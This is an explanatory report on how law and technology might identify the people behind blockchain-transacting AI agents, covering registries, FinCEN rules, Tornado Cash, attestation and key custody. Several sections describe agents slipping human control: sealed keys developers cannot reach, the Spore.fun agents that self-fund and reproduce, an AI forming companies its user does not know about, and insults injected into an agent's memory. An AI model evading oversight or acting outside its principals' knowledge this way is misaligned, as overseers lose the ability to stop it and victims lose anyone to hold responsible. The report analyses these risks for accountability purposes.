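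The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), in its draft of 2 June, gives a committee of officials, lawyers and AI specialists the power to admit applicants. Applicants must disclose criminal convictions, civil judgments and regulatory proceedings involving themselves or their key personnel, and must swear that they can shut the agent down. They may ask to be excused from particular Delaware rules or licences, but the responsible agency can refuse, and a state committee cannot waive federal anti-money-laundering law.

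The draft would reveal more about the agent's conduct than about its owner. It defines records to include everything the agent "receives as input or creates as output", and participants must open all relevant records to audit. These records would preserve Mara's instruction, the web pages the agent read and its reasons for choosing address B, none of which appear in a company register or a travel-rule message. But an applicant must be an entity formed in Delaware, and the definition of an entity excludes individuals, so the sole member of an AIC in the trial would be another company. Applicants must provide names and contact details but need not list beneficial owners. The committee may ask for more information, but it would have to keep everything it received confidential.

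Delaware has not enacted any of this. A resolution asked the state's AI Commission to draft legislation by January 2026, according to Delaware News. After the draft appeared, Spotlight Delaware reported that legislators would not consider it until 2027, and passage needs three-fifths of each house. On 26 October, James Comer, chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, asked the governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). In mid-November, Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, still described it as a proposal and saw a big question about transparency.

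Delaware gets about a third of its revenue from company taxes and fees, and Spotlight Delaware quotes the Secretary of State calling a new type of entity "a huge benefit" to state finances. Because each new registration brings in money, the state has some reason to ask registrants few questions.

Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill for "automated companies" on 29 May 2026. Such a company would have to include "Automatizada" in its name and would be liable with its assets for harm its agents cause. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the inventors of the A-corp, objects that the bill provides no registry, keys or disclosure of beneficial owners, so a victim may not be able to work out which company to sue.

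| Proposal | Borrowed from beneficial ownership | Borrowed from the travel rule | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-corp | A register of human owners | A certificate on every act, which counterparties must check | Academic proposal |
| Werbach's registry | A lasting entry for each agent, modelled on company registration | Not part of the three tiers | Academic proposal |
| Pseudonymous identifiers (Hadfield and colleagues) | A principal on file with a registry | An identifier that accompanies the agent, which counterparties may check | Workshop design |
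| China's identity layer | A verified person or organisation behind each agent's key | A proof with each call, which the receiving service keeps | Built, with launch planned for the third quarter of 2026 |
| Delaware's AIC | A single member known to the state, but not necessarily a human one | A notice to counterparties, without owners' names | Draft bill |

### Who would have to register, and who would notice

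China's system and Delaware's trial cover only people who choose to take part. Arbel and colleagues argue that voluntary registration will not be enough. Market pressure cannot protect a pedestrian who is hit by an AI-driven car and never chose to deal with its owner. Some agents will present false credentials, and both sides of an illegal trade prefer secrecy. Many ordinary businesses would also rather not check closely, because checking costs money and they can't be blamed for what they did not know.

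Under the proposal, any AI agent that takes economically significant actions would need a valid A-corp registration, and businesses would have to check it. A business that failed to check could face joint liability for the harm. If Quay accepted stolen money from an unregistered agent without asking for a certificate, the victim could claim against both Quay and whoever ran the agent. Other possible penalties are exclusion from the legitimate financial system and criminal charges for false credentials. A milder version would apply only to high-risk fields, including finance.

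Joint liability is the strongest part of the proposal, because it gives the victim someone to sue even if nobody identifies the agent's owner. It also gives businesses like Quay a reason to turn unregistered agents away. But joint liability only works if Quay knows it is dealing with an agent. Arbel and colleagues would impose no new checks on people who transact for themselves, and an agent that uses Mara's login or signs with an ordinary blockchain key looks just like Mara.

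Quay could protect itself by asking every customer for proof of being human or a certificate. That would extend the burden to everyone, and Hadfield and colleagues already worry about the trouble identity systems cause people who have to prove they are not agents. They also consider economy-wide customer checks onerous and hard to enforce evenly, and warn that agents shut out of ordinary finance may turn to cryptocurrency. They suggest that AI companies train their agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human has authorised it. Such training would restrain Delta's agent if Delta used a commercial model, but a criminal could run a freely available model and remove the restriction.

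### Straw owners

A registry can verify that Mara exists without establishing that the agent is hers. Nominees already cause this problem in company registers, and agents make it worse because one nominee can cover so many: in the Chinese system, a person who passes the identity check once can then link any number of agents. He et al. expect a black market in verified identities, as has happened with other real-name systems, and accept that a trace may lead to a real person who is not responsible. Checking the person again for each agent would make nominees more expensive, but it would also inconvenience every honest user.

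Capital requirements may be a better obstacle to nominees. A nominee with no money can lend a name to a thousand agents, but not if each agent's company needs its own funds or a surety bond. Arbel and colleagues similarly rely on registration and capital costs to stop AI systems from forming a new A-corp for every task. They also want courts to be quick to pierce the corporate veil. However, the requirement would be hard to set, because an amount large enough to deter a fraud ring would exclude a hobbyist whose agent spends a few dollars a month.

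### Agents that change hands or multiply

Suppose Delta sells its agent to a stranger. If the agent is an A-corp, the sale would take legal effect only once the new owner appeared on the public record. That gives an honest buyer a reason to register, but a dishonest one could take the master key and leave Delta's name on the record. If Delta held the A-corp through another company, Delta could sell that company instead, and the entry would remain correct even though the A-corp had new ultimate owners.

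In the Chinese system, the agent keeps the private key, so a buyer who received the agent's software and storage would probably get the key too. Every trace would lead to Mara until she cancelled the credential. That gives her a good reason to report the sale, just as someone who sells a car no longer wants it registered in their name. Cancellation takes effect quickly because services check the credential at each call that requires one.

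Copies are harder to track. Hadfield and colleagues say that an identity system must record which agents descended from which, and must work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as 20 years. The Chinese system avoids some of this tracking by letting an agent's helpers share its key if they use the same connecting software. A trace still leads to Mara but cannot show which helper acted. A-corp tokens could show this if the managing agent gives each helper its own token and the helpers do not share them.

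A copy of an agent made without its key is unregistered, even if it has the original's instructions and memory. Nothing would prevent this kind of copying, and on a public blockchain the copy could open a new account and begin trading at once. If the key is copied too, the copy can act in the registered owner's name until somebody notices. Sealing the key in a trusted execution environment would prevent it from being copied, though whoever controlled the sealed agent could still use the key.

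## The view that neither regime fits open blockchains

An AI agent can open a blockchain account and start trading without anyone registering it. Some critics see this as a reason to stop extending beneficial-ownership and travel rules to blockchains. They include crypto companies, civil-liberties lawyers and Coin Center, an American research and advocacy group for crypto policy. Most of their arguments predate AI agents and concern anyone who keeps their own keys.

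### Rules that need a firm in the middle

Both regimes rely on private firms to collect names for the state. If Mara's agent runs on her own computer and sends a payment from one self-hosted wallet to another, no firm is required to identify anyone. Stricter enforcement would not reveal a name, because nobody has broken a rule.

A government that still wants to identify the people behind transactions has two main options. It can require exchanges to ask about the people their customers transact with, or it can impose duties on the people who write and maintain the software. Critics object that the first option collects information on people who never agreed to deal with the exchange, and that the second regulates people who have never held anyone else's money.

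They also worry about how far such duties could spread. Coin Center argues in a paper that the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American anti-money-laundering law, is dangerously ambiguous. It warns that a government could abuse the Act's wording to make every American "who pays or is paid" register with the Treasury and report transactions like a bank. That goes far beyond what FinCEN has proposed.

### Three American proposals, all withdrawn

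FinCEN proposed three rules on crypto records between 2020 and 2023 and withdrew all of them in the autumn of 2026.

| Proposal | What it would have done | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Lower thresholds (October 2020, partly with the Federal Reserve) | Cut the record-keeping and travel-rule thresholds for cross-border transfers from 3,000 dollars to 250, and stated expressly that the rules cover crypto-assets | Announced 6 November 2026, in effect from 9 November |
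| Self-hosted wallets (December 2020) | Made banks and money services businesses keep records and verify customers for certain transactions above 3,000 dollars, and report certain transactions above 10,000 | Announced 5 October 2026 |
| Mixing (October 2023) | Made financial firms record and report transactions connected with services or techniques that hide where crypto-assets came from | Announced 5 October 2026 |

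The wallet proposal was the most direct attempt to deal with the missing intermediary. If Mara sent 5,000 dollars' worth of stablecoins from an exchange to a stranger's self-hosted wallet, the exchange would have had to record who controlled that wallet (Croke Fairchild, *§307 and the Self-Hosted Wallet Question*, 2026). If she sent 12,000 dollars' worth, the exchange would also have had to report the transfer to FinCEN. But only the exchange had these duties, so the stranger could have sent the money on to another self-hosted wallet without creating any record of names.

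The industry argued that the rule was unfeasible, according to the lawyer Ethan Ostroff. The Digital Chamber, a trade association, called the reporting technically impossible in most cases, because people can trade on a blockchain without being able to learn each other's names. Its summary suggests that wallet users would have had to report, but the duty fell on banks and money services businesses. "Impossible" also seems too strong because an exchange can ask its customer whom a payment is for, as European exchanges already do. Checking the answer is much harder, and a smart contract that thousands of people use may have no single person behind it to name.

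Coin Center also objected on constitutional grounds. The Fourth Amendment protects Americans against unreasonable searches, but the Supreme Court decided in 1976 that it does not protect records customers have given to their bank. That decision arguably does not apply to a stranger with a self-hosted wallet, who has given Mara's exchange nothing. Coin Center cited the First Amendment too, along with the statute that governs how agencies make rules. The procedural complaint had some force, because FinCEN published the proposal on 23 December 2020 and at first gave the public only until 4 January to comment. The rule never took effect, so no court decided whether it was constitutional.

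Treasury's agenda of rules listed the proposal as withdrawn on 12 April 2024, according to CryptoSlate, and the crypto news site Unchained reported the withdrawal after a Federal Register document that August. FinCEN announced the withdrawal again in October 2026, this time in a notice devoted to it.

The mixing proposal was instead aimed at ransomware gangs and rogue states, which FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, said use mixing to fund their activities and hide the proceeds (quoted in Blockworks' *Coinbase, Blockchain Association challenge FinCEN’s proposed mixer crackdown*). The Blockchain Association, an industry group, answered that FinCEN had ignored the many lawful reasons to mix. The proposal's wording was broad. Digital Money Box's *FinCEN Proposes Insane Special Measures*, a hostile blog post, quotes a definition of a mixer that includes any "code, tool, or function" that facilitates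 mixing. The listed techniques included helping users delay transactions. Read literally, this could cover an agent that Mara had told to spread a purchase over a week.

FinCEN defended the lower thresholds by saying that criminals increasingly moved money in small amounts. Jason Somensatto of Coin Center objected that a 250-dollar threshold would put ordinary people's everyday payments under surveillance, according to 品傳媒's Taiwanese news report *美國FinCEN與聯準會撤回加密貨幣旅行規則提案 250美元門檻喊卡* (2026). The agencies received nearly 3,000 comments, many of them near-identical form letters, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). Some commenters warned that people sending money home to their families would turn to less supervised channels. Others wanted the existing threshold, set in 1995, raised because inflation has eroded it.

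The agencies withdrew the proposals without conceding to critics that they were unconstitutional or unworkable. In October, FinCEN (2026) said it had considered the comments and was acting under the administration's deregulatory agenda, to keep crypto rules "fit-for-purpose". In November, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve cited the time that had passed and changes in crypto markets and the law. The existing 3,000-dollar travel rule remains, and dropping the crypto wording probably does not free exchanges from it, because the agencies had presented that wording as a clarification. A later administration could propose similar rules after a new round of public comment.

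### Tornado Cash and code that nobody controls

The second option, duties on software or its authors, has led to two court cases about the same program. Tornado Cash is a mixer made of smart contracts on Ethereum. Users deposit a fixed amount, say one ether, into a common pool. Each can later withdraw the same amount to a new address by supplying a mathematical proof that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which. The deposits and withdrawals are public, but observers cannot match them with certainty. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change or stop the main pool contracts, which will run for as long as Ethereum does.

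The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in August 2022, saying North Korean hackers had used it to launder more than $455 million. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use its smart contracts for any purpose. Six users sued, and in November 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled for them in Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury.

The sanctions statute allows the government to block "property" in which a foreign person or entity has an interest. The court reasoned that property is something a person can own and keep others from using. Nobody, including the developers, could keep anyone from using the unchangeable smart contracts, and the sanctions had not stopped the North Koreans from using them. The Treasury's regulations also counted contracts and services as property, but the court found that the code was neither. It was not a contract because there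 was no other party to agree to it, and it was not a service because a service requires some human effort and the code was only a tool that people used.

The judges recognised that their reading left a gap criminals could exploit, but said closing it was up to Congress. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025 (crypto.jobs, *Treasury Report Signals Regulatory Shift on Crypto Mixers, Proposes New AML Framework*).

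The decision is narrower than the general principle critics draw from it, that law cannot treat ownerless code as somebody's property. The court interpreted one sanctions statute, did not consider anti-money-laundering duties, and confined its reasoning to contracts that nobody can alter. That reasoning might cover a sealed agent that nobody can change or stop, but it would not cover Delta's agent.

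### The prosecution of Roman Storm

In August 2023, prosecutors in New York charged Roman Storm, a founder of the mixer Tornado Cash, with conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. They relied heavily on what Storm had done besides writing the smart contracts. He had helped run the website through which many people reached the mixer and had profited from a related token, while allegedly knowing that thieves were using the service.

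Storm's defence argued that someone who never controls money cannot transmit it. Judge Katherine Polk Failla rejected that argument before the trial, holding that the criminal statute does not require control of the funds. In August 2025 the jury convicted Storm on the money-transmitting charge, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on the other two charges. The following month Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and in March 2026 prosecutors asked for a retrial on the undecided charges.

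The conviction of Storm, a Tornado Cash developer, is better evidence for the critics than the wallet proposal, because he could not have taken a user's deposit from the unchangeable pools. Coin Center calls the prosecutions of the Tornado Cash and Samourai Wallet developers unwarranted. But prosecutors dropped the allegation about failing to register before Storm's trial, and the jury convicted him of conspiring to transmit money known to come from crime. The verdict therefore doesn't establish that every author of financial software must check customers' identities. Two weeks later, a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime, and that the department would not bring new charges of this type over truly decentralised software whose developers have no custody of users' assets.

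The two cases are compatible because the Fifth Circuit ruled on what the government may do to a program, while the New York jury considered what one person had agreed to do with others. Neither case settles the legal position of a developer who publishes a general framework for building agents, runs no service with it, and later learns that a stranger's agent has laundered money. FATF distinguishes such developers from people with control or sufficient influence, but the critics can fairly point out that an American developer is subject to the criminal statute that Judge Failla interpreted, not to FATF's test.

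### What one name reveals

Anyone who learns who owns a blockchain address can connect that person to every payment to and from it, whereas a stranger can learn almost nothing about a bank account from its number. If Mara's agent pays Quay Lending from a self-hosted wallet, Quay's exchange has to record the sender's name with address A. An employee who reads that record can then look up all the wallet's other transactions, including those unrelated to Quay.

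Mara can't undo this the way a bank can cancel a stolen card. She can't erase the wallet's history, and if she moves her savings to a new address, the ledger shows the move. Coin Center therefore warns that if stablecoins stay on fully public blockchains, requiring their issuers to collect and store identities risks creating "a total financial panopticon".

The files are also worth stealing. In May 2025 Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support staff to copy data on tens of thousands of customers, including home addresses and account balances. A burglar or kidnapper could use such a list to choose victims and find their homes. The travel rule creates more copies because each transfer gives the same details to a second firm, which the sender may never have heard of.

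Supporters of the rules can answer that the names stay in private files, and that banks hold equally sensitive data. But a thief who steals one payment record from a bank learns about one payment, while a record that links a name to a self-hosted address can expose years of them. The Treasury accepted part of the privacy argument in its March 2026 report to Congress, which acknowledges that lawful users may mix their crypto-assets for financial privacy. BlockEden.xyz (2026), the blog of a company that sells blockchain services, gives examples that include hiding personal wealth from public view, protecting business payments and donating anonymously to charity.

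### What critics would do instead

Many critics would focus on people whom investigators can link to a crime. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated Bitcoin Fog, another mixer. The court found the forensic evidence linking Sterlingov to the service reliable enough, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. FinCEN can also act against a single firm. On the day it announced that it was withdrawing the 250-dollar proposal, it cut off the crypto exchange MEXC from the American financial system. Neither action required ordinary users to register their wallets.

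This approach begins after the harm and depends on evidence that may not exist. In a trial over the theft of about 53 million dollars from the trading service Uranium Finance, the defence told the jury that prosecutors could not show "whose fingers were on the keyboard", according to Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told*. Prosecutors often have to answer that defence with evidence from devices, messages and the movement of money. If an agent had carried out the theft, there might have been nobody at the keyboard, and prosecutors would have had to prove what its operator had asked it to do.

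A second idea is to prove a fact about a person without revealing who they are. Suppose a bank checks Mara's passport and puts a signed credential on her phone. When her agent deals with Quay, her phone produces a zero-knowledge proof that she holds a valid credential and is not on a sanctions list. Quay can check the proof without learning her name or which credential produced it. Privacy Pools, a 2023 design for mixers, lets a user prove that a withdrawal came from a set of deposits that excludes known thefts. Coin Center has told the Treasury that technology can enable compliance while reducing the privacy risk.

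Quay can use these proofs to check whether it may accept a payment, but they are much less useful for finding out who made it. A court can obtain the name later only if somebody keeps a way to recover it. If somebody does, as in China's split-knowledge system, the critics' worry about stored identities returns, although the name is stored in fewer places. Mara could also let someone else's agent use her credential, as a nominee lends a name to a company.

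A third alternative is to limit what the agent can do. In *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), Deven Desai and Mark Riedl argue that agents act by sending requests to other software, which can require authentication and block requests that aren't allowed. They expect such controls to make rogue behaviour unlikely, and would hold humans responsible for their agents without making the agents legal persons. They discuss agents in general and do not argue against financial regulation, but their approach suits critics who would rather prevent bad payments than record everyone's name.

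A public blockchain does not block mistaken or fraudulent payments, so the limits have to be in the wallet. A daily spending cap would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's mistaken tip, and a list of permitted recipients could have protected AIxbt, provided the attacker could not change the list. But a fraudster would not set such limits, so the limits protect careful deployers from their own agents better than they protect other people.

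### The regulators' reply

Regulators start with the victim. Someone whose savings a thief has moved to address B can watch the money on the public record and still have nobody to sue. A court can't summon an address, and if the thief never uses a firm that checks identities, even a complete record may not lead to a person. The anonymity that gives honest users privacy also protects the thief. On this view, some names should be collected before any wrongdoing is proven, because investigators need them to prove it.

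In March 2026, FATF called criminals' use of stablecoins through self-hosted wallets and direct transfers a growing concern, according to CryptoSlate's *US Treasury says lawful crypto users may use mixers for financial privacy*. The Treasury sought a compromise in its report that month. Mixers that hold customers' money must register and keep records that police can request, but the Treasury would recommend no new restrictions on mixers that never hold it.

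According to Live Bitcoin News, the report also asks Congress to define, by role, which DeFi participants should have anti-money-laundering duties, and to create a power to block or restrict certain crypto transfers outside ordinary banking channels. Alexander Grieve of the crypto investment firm Paradigm complained that a pending bill, the CLARITY Act, gave open-source developers too little protection. So the dispute over code and persons has moved to Congress, which the Fifth Circuit said was the right place for it.

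Stablecoins have issuers, which gives regulators a partial answer to the claim that self-hosted wallets have no intermediary. In a joint proposal with OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, FinCEN would require American stablecoin issuers to be able to block and freeze tokens, even in transfers between people who are not their customers. However, issuers would have to identify customers and report suspicious activity only when they deal with customers directly, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses FinCEN, OFAC Proposed Rule on Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) explains. A timely freeze could help the victim get the money back even if nobody identified the thief, but ether and bitcoin have no issuer that could freeze them.

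### What changes when an agent holds the key

The arguments about missing intermediaries and exposed histories apply to every self-hosted wallet. Agents weaken the argument about intermediaries a little. A person with a key on a memory stick may depend on no company, but an agent often needs a hosted AI model or a deployer such as Delta, and these companies may hold records that a court can demand. Agents strengthen the argument about exposed histories, because they can pay separately for each article, data feed or medical query. Payments from Mara's agent could show what she was worried about on a particular day, whereas a wallet she used twice a month would show her large purchases.

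The argument about software authors also applies to ordinary wallet software, but agents complicate it. The developers of Tornado Cash wrote a program that did one predictable thing. A company that trains a general AI model can't know which of its millions of users will connect the model to a wallet, and it has even less to do with a particular payment than those developers did. But a deployer that holds a temporary key can move a customer's money, so the critics' best argument doesn't apply to it.

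One objection applies only to agents. Rules that require a sender to name the recipient are based on the assumption that the sender chose whom to pay. If an agent picks the address and copies the holder's name from a fraudulent website, the fraudster determines which name is recorded.

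## Whether the key or the profit shows who stands behind an agent

Rules on crypto-assets mostly treat whoever can use an account's key as the person who controls its money. European exchanges ask customers for a signature to check that a self-hosted wallet is theirs, and FATF's definition of control includes the ability to spend. This works well enough when one person keeps the key on their own phone. With agents, the powers that used to come with the key can be split among different people. For example, Delta can rewrite an agent's instructions without ever having seen its key, and Mara can cut off an agent that signs payments without her approval.

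A valid signature may not reflect the keyholder's intent, even when no AI is involved. In April 2026, attackers widely linked to North Korea took $285 million from Drift Protocol, a trading service, in about 12 minutes. According to FATF, they had used social engineering to obtain transactions that the service's keyholders had authorised in advance. The signatures were valid, but the keyholders did not intend to give the money away.

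Investigators can also ask who profits from an agent. Doing so can lead them to people who never touch the key, but it has its own weaknesses.

### Who can sign, stop, change or empty the wallet

Control of an agent's wallet includes at least four powers: producing a valid signature, stopping further payments, changing the agent's software or the wallet's limits, and sending the whole balance elsewhere. The table applies these to the four ways of giving an agent signing power, with Mara as the user and Delta as the deployer.

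| Arrangement | Sign | Stop | Change | Empty | Evidence an investigator could get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account at a provider | The provider's system, if a request carries the right login or API key | The provider, or anyone who can cancel the API key | Delta | Anyone with the login, within the provider's limits; technically also the provider | The provider's customer file and its logs of logins and requests |
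| Service that checks requests against rules | The service and the user's side together, if the key is in two shares | Either side, by withholding its share | Delta for the agent; the wallet's administrator for the rules | The user, if the service cooperates; the agent only within the rules | The history of the rules and who edited them, and any refused payments |
| Smart account with a temporary key | Mara with the master key; the agent within its limits | Mara, by cancelling the temporary key; Delta, by stopping the agent | Mara for the limits; Delta for the agent | Mara at once; the agent at no more than 500 dollars a day until Friday | Public code and a public history of keys and limits, without names |
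| Key sealed inside the agent's processor | Only the agent's software | Whoever can switch off the machine or stop paying for it | Whoever can approve new software, if anyone can | The software, and anyone who can change it or whose withdrawal orders it obeys | Proof of which code ran, records of approved versions, and the host's payment records |

The provider signs every transaction from a provider account but usually doesn't decide what to send, so it is more useful to find out who had the login. A smart account leaves the best public evidence because anyone can see which address may change the limits, though not whose address it is. Even if Delta can't sign, it can influence payments by changing the agent, unless the agent is sealed and Delta has no way to update it.

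A person may also be acting under an agent's name. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, warn that the host, meaning whoever runs an agent's software, can swap the AI model, alter what it reads or write its answers. They cite a case of developers impersonating their own agents for financial gain, and allegations that others manipulated agents' outputs to advertise tokens or approve salary payments. They also reviewed seven platforms for "autonomous agents". The operator controlled execution on four, and none offered full independence from the host. Even if Delta says its agent picked address B, an employee may have typed the address.

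Their remedy is to publish a description of the agent's model, tools and settings, and attach to each output a proof that it came from that configuration. They built a trading agent that does this for every decision. When an agent calls an AI model over the internet, the proof can be a notarised record of the connection. A call recorded this way typically takes less than three times as long as usual. An investigator with such proofs could rule out some forgeries. But a dishonest host could still withhold decisions it disliked, so a genuine output would not show that the host hadn't interfered.

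### What a sealed key proves

A key created inside a trusted execution environment is the hardest case, because nobody can copy it out and sign in the agent's place. Even then, people may have other ways to take over. When Nous Research, an AI company, wanted an AI to have sole access to a Twitter account, its developers planned to generate the password inside such an environment. They also needed the account to have no phone number and to use an email address that no human could recover, because otherwise a developer could have reset the password.

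A sealed environment can prove to outsiders what it is running, through a procedure called remote attestation. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper on protecting the traffic between agents and AI models, and *TEE Anchor* (2026), on defending the hardware against physical attacks, describe the main steps. Suppose an investigator wants to check a claim that only Delta's published software can use the key to address A:

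1. When the program starts, the processor computes a measurement, a short fingerprint of the exact code it has loaded. Any change to the code produces a different fingerprint.
2. The program adds some data, which could include the public key behind address A and a fresh number from the investigator. The fresh number shows that the answer is new.
3. The processor signs a document containing all this with a key derived from a secret in the chip. The chip's manufacturer vouches for that key through a chain of certificates.
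4. The investigator checks the certificates and the signature, then compares the fingerprint with one computed from the published source code.

If everything matches, and the code creates the key inside the environment and never exports it, the investigator has good evidence that no person holds a copy, which an ordinary signature can't show.

Attestation does not show who chose the code, because anyone can run a published program, and Delta, a competitor and a thief would all get the same fingerprint. It also does not show that the code is safe. If Delta keeps the source secret, the investigator learns only that an unknown program is running unchanged.

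The fingerprint may not even cover the agent. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a design in which the processor measures a public wrapper program containing a safety filter, and the developer loads the agent afterwards. The proof verifies the filter but provides little information about the agent. Many agents also query an AI model on another company's servers, so the attested program may only relay that model's decisions.

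Sealing can also hide evidence. Allen and colleagues point out that a trusted execution environment can conceal the user's intent, the inputs, the program and the outputs. The seal that protects the savings from thieves may therefore hide Mara's instruction and the web page that led the agent to address B. Even complete logs may not establish that an agent's intent was legitimate. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, cautions that neither attestation nor an audit trail can verify this.

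Users also have to place some trust in the hardware. *Towards Decentralized Trust and Governance for SSI-Compliant EUDI Wallets* (2026), on digital identity wallets, accepts that someone who physically opens the chip or taps its internal connections might defeat the protection. Renting the machine from a large cloud company reduces that risk but requires trusting the company. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, objects that cloud customers often have to trust the provider's own opaque verification service instead of checking the hardware's claim directly. Renting from a cloud company does help an investigator, because the company probably knows who pays the bill.

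### Whoever approves the next version

Software needs repairs, so the builders of sealed systems usually want a way to update it. In the identity-wallet design, a group of key-management computers and a smart contract release secret keys only to approved versions of the software.

If an agent's wallet worked this way, whoever approves the versions could approve one that sends the entire balance to an address of their choice, without seeing the key or signing a payment. So an investigator should ask for the approval records before asking who holds the key. If approvals go through a smart contract, the address that submitted each one is public.

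Even if nobody can approve a new version of an agent, the existing one may still contain a function that lets the owner of a certain address empty the wallet at any time. Reading the source code, if it is available, would reveal the function. An agent comes close to having no controller only if nobody can update it, withdraw its money or give it orders.

Even then, somebody can usually stop the agent. In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki (2026) built an agent whose neural network is computed from its private key. The blockchain checks the match at every step, so nobody can quietly substitute another network. The agent ran for 2.36 days on a test network, and its host had to restart it twice. Suzuki acknowledges that the proof does not cover custody of the key, and that a single host could halt or seize the agent. The design therefore gives strong evidence of which agent acted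 but very little about who was in charge of it.

### The Spore.fun experiment

The best-documented attempt to remove human control is Spore.fun. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which rents out computers with trusted execution environments, launched it on 25 December 2024. The project's motto was that only AI should create AI. For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the original agent's posts on X from January to April 2025, traced the agents' transactions on the Solana blockchain and held two interviews with core developers.

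Each agent had a wallet, with its key in the sealed environment, and began by issuing a meme token. It advertised the token on X and was supposed to pay for its computing from its own treasury. If the token's total valuation reached $500,000, the agent could reproduce. Its software would then create a wallet for the child, issue another token and copy the parent's settings with random changes. An agent that didn't reach the target within a set time, such as 14 days, was meant to shut down and send any remaining money to a common treasury.

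Much of this worked. The original agent had two children, called Adam and Eve, followed by generations of six, four and one. But by the time the researchers finished writing, only the original agent, which people had created, remained. On 18 May 2025, its wallet held about $114,000 and its token had a market value of $1.1 million.

Other people's software caused much of the trouble. Automated traders known as snipers watched the public wallets that funded new agents and bought up each new token as soon as it appeared, leaving little for ordinary buyers. Internet users also repeated insults to an agent until the insults filled its memory and it began repeating them. The agents Adam and Eve started with identical settings, yet within two weeks they were posting opposite views on whether humans should help design their offspring. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' separate conversations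 and to chance, and caution against reading it as conscious choice.

Human beings kept a good deal of control throughout:

- **Funding.** The agents lived on money from people who bought their tokens.
- **Updates.** The developers changed the launch procedure twice to defeat the snipers.
- **Hosting.** The agents ran on Phala's network, which the experiment's own creators had built.
- **Offspring.** According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), holders of a parent's token voted on the characteristics and purpose of its children.
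- **Publicity.** X could limit or suspend the accounts, and it required a verified phone number for some kinds of automated access.

The sources disagree about whether the developers could also shut an agent down. The 2025 study mentions a "kill switch" that let them terminate any agent at will. But *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) says that even the original developers could neither terminate a deployed agent nor access its private keys. The later paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but it may describe the intended design or a later version. The earlier account deserves more weight because it draws on interviews with the people who ran the system.

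Both papers could still be right about the keys. Someone who can switch off a sealed agent may be unable to take its money, and if no backup exists, switching it off could leave the money permanently stuck. A developer in that position can stop payments but can't compensate a victim from the wallet.

The 2026 paper usefully sorts such cases by who can intervene at each layer an agent depends on, from cables and internet routing through the blockchain, the computing network and the sealed processor to the agent itself. Hu and Rong argue that each layer's operator has reasons not to answer for the layers above, so no one ends up responsible. This fairly describes how companies might defend themselves, but it doesn't show that nobody can intervene. A machine's owner can unplug it without knowing what it is running, and the agent then survives only if it has money and a copy ready elsewhere.

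### Four kinds of AI-run company

If the key points to nobody, the next place to look is where the money goes. The Tax Justice Network, which wants to count people who benefit from a company among its owners, distinguishes four ways in which AI might be involved:

| Case | Who registers the company? | Who runs it? | Where to look for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI invents a false identity | A person, under the false identity | The person | Behind the false name, as with any nominee |
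| AI mass-produces companies | AI, for a person | The person | Behind the company, as with ready-made companies for sale |
| A person hands a company to AI | A person | AI | The founder's shares, and whoever benefits |
| AI creates its own company | AI | AI | Whoever benefits, if anyone does |

The false identity and the mass-produced companies are old problems that are now easier to create. A person is still in charge, and an ordinary search through owners and controllers would find that person if the records were accurate. A registry could try to exclude AI applicants by testing whether they are human, but the network expects that AI may learn to pass such tests.

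A founder who hands a company to AI can usually still switch the AI off, and so keeps some control. But when AI creates its own company, there may be no founder. For example, someone might ask a freely available AI to make money, and the AI might set up companies that the person neither owns nor knows about. The network argues that people will still want the profits, so a search for those who benefit should find at least one person. It adds that registries may then need information on a company's assets, bank accounts, dividends and other payments, and that anyone found this way could be made liable for harm.

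Establishing who benefits from a company is a much larger task than collecting a passport and a record of shareholdings. The company can truthfully report who owns its shares today, but who benefits from it depends on payments over months or years.

### What the profit shows about Mara and Delta

The network's proposal concerns companies, but an investigator could ask the same question about an agent's wallet. Suppose Mara's 5,000 units earn 400 in a year. Delta takes a fee of 80, a cloud company receives 40 for computing, and Mara keeps 280.

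| Recipient | Share of the 400 | Power over the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mara | 70% | Supplies the money and can withdraw it |
| Delta, and through it Anna and Priya | 20% | Sets the instructions and can stop the agent |
| Cloud company | 10% | Can switch off the machine |

A profit test puts Mara, whom a company register would miss, first. A 25 per cent threshold, like the one many countries use for shares, would identify only her, because Delta, which configured the agent, would fall below it. Without a threshold, the test would also include the cloud company's shareholders, who know nothing about her. A more sensible test would separate people entitled to what is left after costs from suppliers paid an ordinary price. Mara would then count because she benefits and Delta because it controls the agent.

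The result also depends on the period examined. If address B belongs to a fraudster, that one payment can show who profited from the theft, which an investigator would want to know, but the fraudster isn't the agent's owner. The flow of money over the agent's lifetime is better evidence of whom it normally works for.

Investigators have traced profits to insiders before. FATF describes Forsage, a pyramid scheme built on smart contracts, whose founders claimed that all income went to users, although part of the code sent money directly to wallets the founders controlled. In another American case, the developer of the SafeMoon token and two associates said that funds supporting the token were locked, but secretly kept the ability to withdraw them and made more than $7 million. These cases support following the money, but they come from investigations that succeeded, so they can't be used to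 estimate how often the trail ends at an address nobody can identify.

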